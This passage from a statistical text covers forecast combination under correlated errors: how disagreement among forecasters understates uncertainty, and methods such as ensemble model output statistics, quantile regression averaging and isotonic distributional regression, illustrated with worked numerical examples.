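Disagreement now has a small effect on the width, because q grows with the differences among the forecasts. The weights are only estimates, and errors in them matter more when the forecasts lie far apart. Suppose that n is 20 and that Ŝ happens to equal the true S of Example A. For the forecasts 48, 50, 52 and 54, q is 2.5 and the 95 per cent interval is ±7.0, compared with ±6.2 for known S. For exactly 95 per cent coverage over repeated samples, the degrees of freedom fall to n − K + 1 = 17, the squared scale rises by the factor 20/17, and the interval becomes ±7.7.

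### How many independent forecasters a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed dependence as a head count, the number of independent forecasters who would give the same precision. For equally accurate forecasters with a common correlation this number is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

which is 4/2.5 = 1.6 in Example A. It can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2 in this case, however large the panel. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached a similar conclusion for experts who supply probabilities: m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, with k no larger than m.

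The table applies the formula to panels of 4 and 20. For normally distributed errors, the last two columns give the coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval around the mean when the user assumes the errors are independent.

| Correlation | 4 forecasters are worth | 20 forecasters are worth | Upper limit | Coverage with 4 | Coverage with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5 | 88% | 63% |
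| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 | 78% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 71% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 69% | 35% |

Treating the errors as independent when they are correlated is a worse mistake with a larger panel, because the assumed variance keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of forecasters, while the true variance hardly changes. Even a correlation of 0.2, which many people would call weak, reduces coverage to 63 per cent with twenty forecasters.

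Real panels are often near the bottom of the table. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, studied four large econometric models' forecasts of American nominal and real output growth, one to four quarters ahead, for 1971 to 1982. The 48 pairwise correlations between the models' errors all lay between 0.82 and 0.96. For nominal growth one quarter ahead they averaged 0.86, so by the formula the four models were equivalent to 1.12 independent ones. Averaging the forecasts reduced the mean squared error by a similar factor of about 1.1, from an average of 20.1 for the individual models to 18.2. Assuming independence would have given a mean squared error of about 5 for the average, and a 95 per cent interval based on that figure would have contained roughly 70 per cent of outcomes.

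Magnus and Vasnev (2023), in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast*, found that reasonable confidence bands usually require assuming a correlation above 0.7. They used this result to explain why central bank forecasts, in their case the Bank of Japan's, are so often misleadingly precise.

### Estimating the correlations from short records

An error covariance matrix for K forecasters has K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 10 for 4 forecasters and 4,095 for 90. Survey records also have many gaps. The American Survey of Professional Forecasters had 90 to 100 participants over the 108 quarters from 1991 to 2017, and nearly 70 per cent of the possible forecasts are missing. If two members each answered 30 per cent of the time, independently, both would have answered in about ten quarters. Estimating each covariance from a different set of quarters can also produce an impossible matrix,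 in which some combination of forecasts has a negative error variance.

High correlation makes the optimal weights fragile. Take two forecasters whose errors have standard deviations of 4 and 5. The best weight on the second, the less accurate one, is

(16 − 20ρ) / (41 − 40ρ).

The weight on the worse forecast is 0.15 at a correlation of 0.7 and zero at 0.8. Above that it is negative, because subtracting some of the worse forecast removes part of the error that both share. Clemen and Winkler observed correlations from 0.82 to 0.96, and over that range the weight falls from −0.05 to −1.23. An error of a few hundredths in the estimated correlation can therefore change the combined forecast a lot.

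One study estimated S, the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, from a moving window of past occasions and tried several window lengths. In one case with a window of five, the four models forecast 8.5, 7.4, 3.3 and 7.6 per cent. The estimated weights were −2.36, 0.12, 3.36 and −0.11, so the combined forecast was −9.0 per cent. The outcome was 6.8 per cent.

These weights also make the combination look more accurate than it will be, as any weights do when they are fitted and assessed on the same record. With normal errors, the estimated minimum variance is on average (n − K + 1)/n times the true one, and the error variance on new occasions is 1 + (K − 1)/(n − K) times the true minimum. For four forecasters and five occasions, the two factors are 0.4 and 4. In Example A, the estimated standard deviation is then about 2 and the actual one is 6.3, which is worse than that of any single forecaster.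 With twenty occasions, the factors are 0.85 and 1.19, and a normal 95 per cent interval that ignores the estimation error covers the outcome a little under 90 per cent of the time.

Clemen and Winkler compared several alternatives to estimated optimal weights, using windows of 20 occasions and scoring every method on forecasts outside its fitting window. Across the two variables and four horizons, the simple average's mean squared error averaged 17.6 per cent lower than that of the combination with estimated optimal weights. Estimation error alone would account for nearly all of this, since removing a 1.19-fold increase in mean squared error gives a reduction of 1 − 1/1.19, or 16 per cent. Forcing the combined forecast to lie between the lowest and highest individual forecasts reduced the mean squared error by only 6.9 per cent. Setting all correlations to zero when computing the weights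 reduced it by 17.4 per cent, almost as much as the simple average.

That last result may explain why the independence assumption is still used. It gives sensible weights, because four forecasters of similar accuracy receive nearly equal ones. But also setting the correlations to zero in the variance formula makes the width wrong by a factor of almost two for these four models. A user can assume independence for the weights and still compute the width from wᵀSw with the correlations included, or from the combination's own past errors.

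A more principled repair combines the past errors with prior beliefs about their covariance matrix. Clemen and Winkler began with a matrix that gave all forecasters the same error variance and every pair a correlation of 0.7. They weighted this matrix as if it came from α past occasions and updated it with the real ones. For nominal growth one quarter ahead, the mean squared error of the combined forecast fell from 25.3 without the prior to 21.6 with α = 4 and 18.4 with α = 100, close to the simple average's 18.2. The prior also stabilises the width if its correlation is realistic. With four forecasters and a true correlation of 0.86, relying entirely on a prior correlation of 0.7 would make the standard deviation 7 per cent too small, and a prior correlation of zero would make it 47 per cent too small.

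### What disagreement measures

A user can measure how much the forecasts disagree without any record of past errors. This makes it tempting to conclude that next year's outcome is fairly certain when the forecasts for it are close together.

We can write each forecaster's error as the sum of a common error, which all forecasters make, and an individual error, which is independent across forecasters. If every forecaster's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the common error has variance ρσ² and the individual error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². In Example A, the error variance of 16 is the sum of 8 from the common error and 8 from the individual error.

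The common error cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another, so only the individual errors create disagreement. Measure disagreement by the sample variance

D = Σₖ (f(k) − f̄)² / (K − 1),

where f̄ is the mean forecast. Its average value is the individual variance, 8 in Example A. The mean forecast, however, has error variance 8 + 8/4 = 10, the whole of the common error plus a quarter of the individual error.

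If the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and each forecaster stays as accurate as before, the error variance of 16 splits into 12.8 that the forecasters share and 3.2 specific to each. Typical disagreement, as a standard deviation, falls from 2.8 to 1.8, which makes the panel look more certain, but the standard deviation of the mean forecast's error rises from 3.2 to 3.7.

| | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
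|---|---|---|
| Common variance | 8 | 12.8 |
| Individual variance (average disagreement) | 8 | 3.2 |
| Error variance of the mean of four | 10 | 13.6 |
| Coverage of mean ± 1.96 × √disagreement | 92% | 66% |
| Coverage of mean ± 1.96 × √(disagreement/4) | 62% | 37% |

The coverage figures are calculated from the average disagreement, assuming normally distributed errors. The last row uses the standard error of the four forecasts' mean, which treats the forecasts as a random sample around the truth and so assumes that their errors are independent.

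No statistic computed from one set of forecasts can recover the error they share. Suppose the forecasts are 48, 50, 52 and 54. If every forecaster had made an additional error of +20, the forecasts would be 68, 70, 72 and 74. The differences between them, and so any measure of disagreement, would be the same, but every error would have changed by 20. Only outcomes can distinguish the two cases, so the user needs either past errors or an assumption about the correlation.

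### Disagreement in surveys

The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for probabilities as well as point forecasts, so researchers can compare disagreement among forecasters with the uncertainty each one reports. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992, first published in 1987) made this comparison for 1969 to 1981 in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, using the 80 people who had answered at least twelve times.

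In the table below, stated uncertainty is the standard deviation of a member's own distribution, averaged over members and years, and disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' point forecasts. The error columns give the root mean square error of the average point forecast. These errors are approximate because they are computed here from the mean and standard deviation of the yearly errors. All figures are in percentage points, and growth means nominal output growth.

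| Quarters to the end of the target year | Growth: disagreement | Growth: stated uncertainty | Growth: error | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: stated uncertainty | Inflation: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 2½ | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 3½ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| 4½ | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.9 |

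Disagreement among the forecasters was smaller than the average forecast's error in all eight cases. For inflation 4½ quarters ahead, for example, the forecasters differed from one another by about 0.7 points, but their forecasts were on average 1.2 points too low because nearly all of them underestimated the rising inflation of the 1970s. Their stated uncertainty was only a slightly better guide to the error at that horizon.

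Zarnowitz and Lambros also examined whether disagreement and stated uncertainty rise and fall together. Pooling the four horizons, they found that a one-point increase in disagreement went with an increase of about 0.2 points in stated uncertainty, for both growth and inflation. The correlations were 0.71 for growth and 0.53 for inflation, partly because both measures rise with the horizon. Within a single horizon the results were mixed, and at the shortest horizon both relationships were slightly negative. Each horizon had only ten to thirteen yearly observations, so all these estimates are imprecise. They concluded that disagreement probably often understates the level of uncertainty and may exaggerate how much uncertainty varies.

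Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested that disagreement is only weakly linked to uncertainty because forecasters have a strong incentive to avoid making an error alone when the outlook is unclear. They therefore pay more attention to each other's views, and their forecasts bunch together when uncertainty is high. Zarnowitz and Lambros also cited contrary evidence from Bomberger and Frazer (1981), who found that disagreement about inflation in another survey closely tracked a weighted average of past forecast errors, with an r² of 0.77. They considered this suggestive but inconclusive, since the errors in that survey were correlated over time, which could account for much of the association.

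### The mean forecast or a typical forecaster

Lahiri and Sheng showed in 2010 how disagreement and the error of the mean forecast add up. For any set of forecasts and any outcome,

average of the squared individual errors = (y − f̄)² + average of (f(k) − f̄)².

For forecasts of 48, 50, 52 and 54 and an outcome of 56, the errors are 8, 6, 4 and 2, and their squares average 30. The mean forecast of 51 misses by 5, which contributes 25, and the spread of the forecasts contributes the other 5. The identity requires no assumption about distributions. In Example A it gives 16 = 10 + 6 on average. The spread term is 6 rather than 8 because its divisor is K, not K − 1.

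Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that a policy maker should measure the uncertainty of a combined forecast by that of a typical forecaster drawn at random from the panel. With many forecasters, individual errors average out, so the mean forecast's error reflects only common shocks, and a measure based on it omits disagreement. They argue for including disagreement because greater disagreement may itself be a sign of greater uncertainty, because the theory of model averaging includes the differences between models in the total variance, and because central banks need credible bands for the forecasts they publish.

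This is the wrong quantity for a prediction interval centred on the mean forecast. In Example A it gives a standard deviation of 4 instead of 3.16, so a nominal 95 per cent interval of ±7.8 around the mean contains 98.7 per cent of outcomes. That interval would be correct if it were centred on the forecast of one randomly chosen member. The argument about central banks also counts against a published band that is systematically too wide, since such a band is not calibrated either.

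The paper's measurements are still useful for estimating the typical forecaster's uncertainty. Reifschneider and Tulip built a benchmark for the Federal Reserve's policy committee by averaging the forecasters' root mean square errors. This gives a smaller number than averaging the squares first and then taking the root, unless all forecasters are equally accurate. For two forecasters with standard deviations of 3 and 5, the first method gives 4.0 and the second gives 4.1. Lahiri and colleagues found very small differences between the two methods for professional forecasters. They also grouped households' answers to a University of Michigan survey by age, sex and income, and there the first method gave results 2 to 14 per cent lower, depending on the period.

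### Scaling up the spread

If the user knows the correlation, even roughly, then disagreement can be converted into a width. Under the equal-variance split, disagreement averages (1 − ρ)σ² and the mean forecast's error variance is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). Dividing the second by the first gives the factor

ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/K.

In Example A this factor is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which raises 8 to 10. At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is 4.25, which raises 3.2 to 13.6.

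Gaba, Popescu and Chen (2019), in *Assessing Uncertainty from Point Forecasts*, call such a multiplier an augmentation factor. Theirs scales the dispersion of the point forecasts to match that of the predictive distribution, and depends on the number of forecasts and the correlation between them. They also allow for the user's uncertainty about the distribution's parameters, and show that ignoring either this uncertainty or the dependence between forecasts can make the distribution unrealistically narrow.

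Parameter uncertainty matters a great deal in a small panel. With four forecasts, D has only three degrees of freedom, and if the errors are normal and the correlation is known, the exact interval is

f̄ ± t × √(D × (ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/K)),

where t is the quantile of Student's distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For K = 4 and 95 per cent this is 3.18, instead of the normal 1.96. Forecasts of 48, 50, 52 and 54 have D = 6.67, so the interval is ±9.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and ±16.9 at 0.8. Winkler's formula with S known gave ±6.2 for the same forecasts at a correlation of 0.5. The difference is the price of having no record of the forecasters' variances and estimating σ² from four numbers.

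Gaba and colleagues tried their model on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock once, before knowing demand, and loses money on unsold items and missed sales. Their model's order quantities varied more than those from other methods but erred in the direction that loses less money, and expected profit was higher.

The factor that converts disagreement among the forecasts into an error variance is least reliable when the errors are highly correlated, which is also when it matters most. With four forecasters, it is 4.8 at a correlation of 0.82 and 24.3 at 0.96, so the interval widths differ by a factor of 2.2 across the range of correlations that Clemen and Winkler observed. Magnus and Vasnev also describe how, with three or more forecasts, the estimated variance typically grows without limit as the correlation rises. Agreement among forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy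 if the user knows that they would have been similar whether or not they were accurate.

In Gneiting and Raftery's sea-level pressure experiment with five weather-model runs, the standard deviations that did best on the proper scores were 1.62 to 2.41 times that of the runs, so the variances were 2.6 to 5.8 times as large. If the runs were equally accurate, variance factors of that size would correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.85.

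### When disagreement is a useful signal

Intervals built from past errors hardly change width from one occasion to the next, as the pandemic showed. Disagreement among the forecasts is known when they are made, so its defenders can accept that its level is wrong as a measure of uncertainty and still find its changes useful.

Changes in disagreement are informative only if the error variances themselves change. In Example A, the mean forecast's error is the common error plus the average of the individual errors, while disagreement depends only on how the individual errors differ from their average. With normal errors, disagreement is independent of the mean forecast's error, so the mean forecast is no less accurate when the four forecasts lie far apart. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) prove a related result for the linear pool, which is the average of the forecasters' own distributions. Under conditions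 that include joint normality, disagreement within the pool does not help to predict the squared forecast error.

Suppose instead that one occasion in five is turbulent, and that all error standard deviations in Example A are then 8 instead of 4. The mean forecast's error variance is 10 on calm occasions and 40 on turbulent ones, which averages 16. A normal 95 per cent interval of constant width, based on this 16, covers 98.7 per cent on calm occasions and 78 per cent on turbulent ones. Disagreement, D, averages 8 on calm occasions and 32 on turbulent ones, so it is informative here, but it is very noisy with four forecasters. On any one occasion, D has a 95 per cent probability of falling between 0.07 and 3.1 times its expected value. Multiplying D by 1.25 to estimate the error variance would therefore give intervals that vary greatly in width even in calm conditions.

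Weather forecasters have a method that lets the data decide how much to trust the spread. They run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions and call the collection of runs an ensemble. Ensemble model output statistics, which meteorologists introduced in 2005, gives the outcome a normal distribution with

mean μ = a + b(1) f(1) + … + b(K) f(K) and variance v = c + d × D,

where D is the ensemble variance. The user fits it in four steps.

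1. Choose a calibration window of recent occasions.
2. For trial values of a, the b(k), c and d, with c and d not negative, compute μ and v for each occasion in the window.
3. Score each distribution with the CRPS, which for a normal distribution is √v × (z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π), where z = (y − μ)/√v, and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density.
4. Search numerically for the values with the lowest average score, and apply them to the new forecasts. The 95 per cent interval is μ ± 1.96 × √v.

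If the estimate of d is zero, the spread has no effect and the method gives a constant width, like the normal variant based on past errors. If the estimate of c is zero, d is an augmentation factor estimated from outcomes instead of from an assumed correlation. The method doesn't require an estimate of S, because c and d account for the common error.

For the turbulent version of Example A, a least-squares regression of squared errors on D shows what to expect from panels of different sizes. Minimizing the CRPS instead would give somewhat different coefficients.

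| Panel | Fitted variance | Calm occasions: fitted, on average (true) | Turbulent occasions: fitted, on average (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 forecasters | 10.4 + 0.44 × D | 13.9 (10) | 24.4 (40) |
| 50 forecasters | 1.3 + 0.92 × D | 8.7 (8.2) | 30.7 (32.6) |

With four forecasters, the fitted coefficient is only about a third of the 1.25 factor linking average disagreement to the error variance, because D is so noisy that following it closely would add more error than it removed. The fitted intervals are therefore still too narrow in turbulent periods, though less so than intervals of constant width. With fifty forecasters, the method tracks changes in the error variance well.

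All this assumes that the common and individual variances rise together. That is reasonable for an ensemble of weather runs, because the runs start from different states of the atmosphere and drift apart on days when small differences matter. Members of an economic survey can read each other's forecasts and move closer together in a crisis, and then the spread may fall as the common error grows. We can check the record for this only if it contains enough turbulent occasions to estimate d. In the example above, a window of 40 occasions would contain about eight turbulent ones, and 40 quarters of a survey take ten years to collect.

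## Regressing the outcome's quantiles on the forecasts

Unlike ensemble model output statistics, which assumes a normal distribution, quantile regression averaging (QRA) assumes no particular shape. It estimates each end of the interval separately, as a weighted sum of the forecasts. Taylor and Bunn used quantile regression in 1998 to combine forecasts of quantiles, and Nowotarski and Weron applied it to point forecasts in 2015. Their idea came from Team Poland's entry in the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition, where teams using variants of it took the top two places in the electricity price track (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, 2022).

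For a quantile level τ, QRA sets

q(τ) = b(0) + b(1) f(1) + … + b(K) f(K),

where f(1), …, f(K) are the forecasts for one occasion. The intercept b(0) and the weights b(k) differ from level to level. The user works in three steps:

1. Choose a calibration window and the levels, such as 0.05 and 0.95 for a 90 per cent interval.
2. For each level, find the intercept and weights that give the lowest total pinball loss over the window.
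3. Put the new forecasts into the formula for each level.

Repeating step 2 for 99 percentiles gives a full distribution. The pinball loss is piecewise linear, so each search is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. With a single forecast whose weight is fixed at 1, the best intercept is the τ-quantile of the past errors. Intervals from past errors are therefore a special case of QRA in which only the intercept is estimated.

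### How a gap between forecasters widens the interval

Suppose two forecasters have met only three situations, five times each. The last two columns give the second-lowest and second-highest of the five outcomes in each situation, which are the quantiles that minimise the pinball loss within that group.

| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Outcomes | 0.25 quantile | 0.75 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
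| 50 | 50 | 45, 48, 50, 52, 54 | 48 | 52 |
| 54 | 50 | 44, 48, 52, 56, 61 | 48 | 56 |
| 60 | 60 | 56, 58, 61, 62, 67 | 58 | 62 |

QRA has three coefficients at each level, so it can match all three rows exactly, and no other coefficients have a lower loss. The solutions are

q(0.25) = −2 + f(2) and q(0.75) = 2 + f(1).

If both forecasters issue 53, QRA's 50 per cent interval is [51, 55]. If they issue 57 and 49, it is [47, 59], three times as wide. An interval based on the past errors of the plain mean would be 53 plus or minus 4 in both cases. QRA uses past outcomes to estimate how much to widen the interval as the gap between the forecasts grows, without an estimate of the error correlation.

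### Crossing quantiles

In this record, forecaster 1 was never below forecaster 2. Suppose they now forecast 50 and 56, respectively. The formulas put the 0.25 quantile at 54 and the 0.75 quantile at 52, so the lower end of the interval lies above the upper end, which is called quantile crossing. It can happen because the user fits each level separately, and two lines with different slopes must meet somewhere.

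The usual repair is to sort the estimated quantiles, which gives [52, 54]. Sorting always improves the score, because if the estimates at levels τ₁ < τ₂ are out of order by d, exchanging them lowers the sum of their pinball losses by (τ₂ − τ₁) × d, whatever the outcome. But the sorted interval still isn't sensible, because it is only 2 wide when the forecasters disagree more than they ever have.

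A linear formula responds to the signed gap, f(1) − f(2), so if the interval widens when forecaster 1 is higher, it must narrow when forecaster 1 is lower. Lipiecki and Uniejewski avoid this by sorting the forecasts before the regression, so the first input is always the lowest and the last is always the highest. With sorted inputs, the forecasts 50 and 56 in the example give [48, 58]. Sorting discards who issued which forecast. This does no harm with their 25 neural networks, which differ only by chance, but it would lose useful information if one forecaster were much better than the rest. In that case, a user can keep one column per forecaster and add the range of the forecasts as another input.

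### Why similar forecasts make the weights unstable

Let m be the mean of two forecasts and g the first minus the second. Then

b(1) f(1) + b(2) f(2) = (b(1) + b(2)) × m + ½ (b(1) − b(2)) × g.

The sum of the weights is easy to estimate, because m usually varies a lot. Their difference has to be estimated from the variation in g, which is small when the forecasts are nearly the same. Suppose that g has a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 4, and the window holds 100 occasions. The standard error of each weight is then about 1.0 for the median and 1.7 for the 5 per cent quantile, so true weights of 0.5 and 0.5 can easily be estimated as 1.5 and −0.5. Such errors in the weights matter little while the two forecasts stay close together, but if the forecasts differ by 5 one day, the errors shift the estimated median by 5.

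Each additional forecaster adds a weight to estimate at every quantile level. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, argue that a larger set of forecasts can make QRA worse because the estimation error grows with the number of inputs, and highly correlated forecasts add little new information to make up for it.

With 25 forecasters there are 26 coefficients per quantile level, and the fitted quantile normally passes exactly through 26 of the past outcomes. In a window of 364 days, at most three outcomes lie below the fitted 1 per cent quantile. Its position therefore depends on about 29 of the 364 outcomes, and the fit follows whatever chance pattern they form. New outcomes don't follow that pattern, so more of them fall outside the interval than the stated level implies. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* reports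 that QRA intervals for electricity prices tend to be too narrow.

### Reducing the number of inputs

The simplest remedy is to average the forecasts first and regress on the average f̄ alone:

q(τ) = b(0) + b(1) f̄.

Marcjasz and colleagues named this the quantile regression machine, or QRM. It has two coefficients per quantile level, however many forecasters there are. In *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) had four forecasts from one model trained on histories of different lengths, and preferred QRM to a quantile regression on all four forecasts.

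Under QRM, the interval's width no longer depends on disagreement among the forecasts, but it still depends on the forecast's level. In Gneiting's simulated asset price, every quantile is a fixed multiple of the true mean, which the statistician issued as the forecast. The multiple is 0.004 at the 5 per cent level, for example, and 3.84 at the 95 per cent level. A regression on this one forecast would estimate these multiples and so correct the varying gap between mean and median. The fitted quantile lines would cross at zero, which is harmless for a price that is never negative but would matter for electricity, whose day-ahead price in Germany fell to −500 euros per megawatt-hour on 2 July 2023.

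An approach between QRA and QRM replaces the forecasts with a few factors. Principal component analysis finds uncorrelated weighted sums of the forecasts that account for most of their joint variation. Because these factors are uncorrelated, their coefficients do not trade off against each other as the weights of similar forecasts do. Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2016) introduced this approach to automate the choice among a large set of forecasting models. They had 32 forecasts and recommended a single factor, which represented the average level of the forecasts and so made the method equivalent to QRM. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023) started from 673 forecasts, all from one model trained on windows of 56 to 728 days. They chose the number of factors by a statistical criterion, and using up to six improved the forecasts.

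Factors alone did not improve much on QRA and QRM in that study. The larger gain came from rescaling the data before finding the factors:

1. For each occasion, compute the mean f̄ and the standard deviation s of the forecasts.
2. Subtract f̄ from every forecast and from the outcome, and divide the results by s.
3. Find the factors and run the quantile regression on the rescaled data.
4. Multiply the new quantile by the new s and add the new f̄.

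If the rescaled quantiles are −2.5 and 3.1, forecasts with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2 give the interval [45, 56.2]. With a standard deviation of 1, they give [47.5, 53.1]. The interval's width is proportional to the forecasts' standard deviation, as it is in ensemble model output statistics when the constant c is zero. If all the forecasts were equal, the interval would have zero width, which is unlikely with 673 forecasts but a serious risk with three or four.

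The lasso keeps the original forecasts and penalises large weights. It minimises

total pinball loss + λ × (|b(1)| + … + |b(K)|),

and the penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. Lipiecki and Uniejewski try 20 values of λ for each of the 99 percentiles and choose the one with the best balance between fit and the number of forecasters kept. A drawback is that the penalty also pulls the sum of the weights towards zero. The estimated quantile then moves less than one for one with the forecasts, even when the forecasters are right about the size of the movement. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* adds that the lasso lowers the pinball loss of QRA considerably but does not completely cure the narrow intervals.

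### Changing the loss

That paper's own remedy leaves the inputs alone and smooths the loss. Write u for the outcome minus the estimated quantile, H for a bandwidth, and Φ and φ for the standard normal distribution function and density. The smoothed loss is

H × φ(u/H) + u × (τ − Φ(−u/H)).

The paper prints Φ(u/H) in the last term, which would make the loss negative for large errors. The smoothed loss equals the average pinball loss after adding normal noise with standard deviation H to the outcome. It has no kink, so a single outcome crossing the line has less influence on the weights. The method also estimates the quantiles of the outcome plus noise, which lie further apart than those of the outcome.

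The bandwidth is H = 1.06 × σ / N^(1/5), where σ measures the spread of the residuals and N is the number of past occasions. For the paper's 182 days, H is 0.37σ. If the errors are normal, this multiplies the interval's width by √(1 + 0.37²), an increase of about 7 per cent. For 1,000 days the increase is 3.5 per cent. The extra width does not depend on the number of forecasters, although the overfitting that it offsets does.

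Estimates of tail quantiles depend on few outcomes because a quantile is determined by how many outcomes lie on each side of it, not by how far away they are. *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices* (Janczura, 2024) replaces the absolute distances used in quantile regression with squared ones. The τ-expectile of a distribution is the number e at which τ times the average excess above e equals (1 − τ) times the average shortfall below it, so the 0.5-expectile is the mean.

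In Example B, the 0.9 quantile of the errors is 5 and the 0.9 expectile is 3.4. The typing mistake that turns the 9 into 90 leaves the quantile unchanged but raises the expectile to 29.7, because the expectile depends on the size of every error. Janczura therefore recommends first compressing the prices with a function similar to a logarithm, which reduces the influence of price spikes. Expectiles must also be converted to quantiles, since the share of outcomes below the 0.9 expectile is generally not 90 per cent. Janczura fits expectiles at many levels from 0.001 to 0.999 and searches numerically for the distribution that best reproduces them.

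### Higher forecasts, higher outcomes

All these regressions assume that the quantiles are linear functions of their inputs. A weaker assumption is that the outcome tends to be higher when the forecast is higher. More precisely, for every threshold z, the probability that the outcome is at most z never rises as the forecast rises, or equivalently, no quantile falls. Under this condition the outcomes are stochastically ordered by the forecast, and a method that enforces it is called isotonic, meaning order-preserving.

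Quantiles can fall as the forecast rises, contrary to the assumption, when the spread changes a lot with the forecast. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulated series, the forecast m equals the true mean, and the outcome's standard deviation is 1 + m when m is above −1. The 5 per cent quantile therefore falls from −1.6 when the forecast is 0 to −2.9 when it is 2. A quantile regression can represent this with a weight of −0.64 on the forecast, but an isotonic method cannot.

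Small changes in spread matter much less. For example, two normal distributions with means of 50 and 52 and standard deviations of 4 and 4.4 break the assumption only for thresholds below 30, which is five standard deviations below both means.

### Isotonic distributional regression on four points

Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, turned the assumption into an estimation method, IDR for short. Among all sets of distributions that respect the ordering, it finds the one with the lowest average CRPS on the past record. The CRPS adds up squared differences over all thresholds, so the method can treat each threshold separately:

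1. Sort the past occasions by their forecasts.
2. For a threshold z, write 1 for each outcome that is at most z and 0 for each outcome above it.
3. Read from left to right. The numbers should never rise. Wherever a number is higher than its left neighbour, replace both with their average. If the new average is still higher than the number or block on its left, pool again.
4. Repeat for every past outcome as the threshold. Nothing changes between two neighbouring outcomes.

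Step 3 is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Suppose the past forecasts were 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the outcomes were 14, 33, 21 and 27.

| Threshold | Outcome at most z? | Probability after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 21 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 |
| 27 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ |
| 33 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

At the threshold 27, the second and third numbers are in the wrong order, and their average is ½. The fourth number, 1, is higher than ½, so all three take their average, ⅔. Each position in the lists belongs to one forecast. The forecasts 20 and 30 share a distribution with probability ½ on 21, ⅙ on 27 and ⅓ on 33. The forecast 40 has probability ⅔ on 27 and ⅓ on 33, and the forecast 10 has probability 1 on 14.

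For a new forecast between two old ones, the user interpolates between their distributions. A forecast of 36 is six-tenths of the way from 30 to 40, so its distribution is 0.4 times the distribution for 30 plus 0.6 times the one for 40. This gives probabilities of 0.2 for an outcome of 21, 0.47 for 27 and 0.33 for 33. The formulas printed by Henzi and colleagues and by Lipiecki and colleagues swap the two weights, which would give a forecast just above 30 almost the distribution for 40.

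For forecasts beyond the range of past ones, IDR repeats the distribution at the end of the range. A forecast of 55 gets the same distribution as 40, with no probability above 33, whereas adding the four past errors (4, 13, −9 and −13) to 55 would give values from 42 to 68. IDR's distributions can never extend beyond the highest past outcome, which is a serious fault when market prices rise to new highs. IDR also has trouble at the lower end of the example, where it gives a single past outcome a probability of 1 because the lowest forecast happened to go with the lowest outcome. Lipiecki and colleagues found the method weaker for extreme percentiles than for central ones.

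In return, the user has nothing to tune. Henzi and colleagues prove that, among ordered distributions, the solution with the lowest CRPS on the past record also has the lowest pinball loss at every level and the lowest interval score on that record. It is also calibrated on that record. In the example, three occasions have a probability of ⅔ for an outcome of at most 27, and two of the three outcomes were at most 27.

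### One forecast: EasyUQ

*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) applies IDR to a single stream of forecasts, which can come from a physical model, a statistical model or a human expert. Apart from the interpolation, IDR uses only the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster who is always 10 too high, or whose forecasts are in the wrong units, gets the same distributions as one without the fault. This is useful to someone who does not know whether a forecaster reports means or medians.

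Walz and colleagues tested EasyUQ on weather records, which are long enough for it to perform at its best. For the temperature above a point in Poland, they had 5,114 past forecasts and outcomes. The errors have much the same distribution whatever the forecast, and EasyUQ scored about the same as a conformal method with a fixed spread. Daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport, by contrast, is often exactly zero and never negative, and the uncertainty is much larger when the forecast is for heavy rain. Distributions made by shifting one set of errors put some probability on negative rainfall. EasyUQ puts probability only on outcomes that have occurred, and its distributions change in width and shape with the forecast. It scored better than the conformal method at every lead time from one to five days.

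The distributions are step functions, which is awkward for a continuous quantity. Smooth EasyUQ spreads each step with a bell-shaped curve and preserves the ordering, but the user must choose the curve's width and how heavy its tails are. Walz and colleagues advise against smoothing unless the outcome is known to be continuous, and the unsmoothed version did better for rainfall. Henzi and colleagues instead smoothed the steps by fitting the method on many random halves of the record and averaging the resulting distributions. In their simulations, this nearly always lowered the CRPS slightly.

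### Ordering several forecasts

With several forecasters, "higher" needs a definition. Consider three, applied to two forecasters.

| Ordering | Occasion B counts as higher than A if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Componentwise | every forecaster's forecast is at least as high on B | A = (47, 50), B = (48, 55) |
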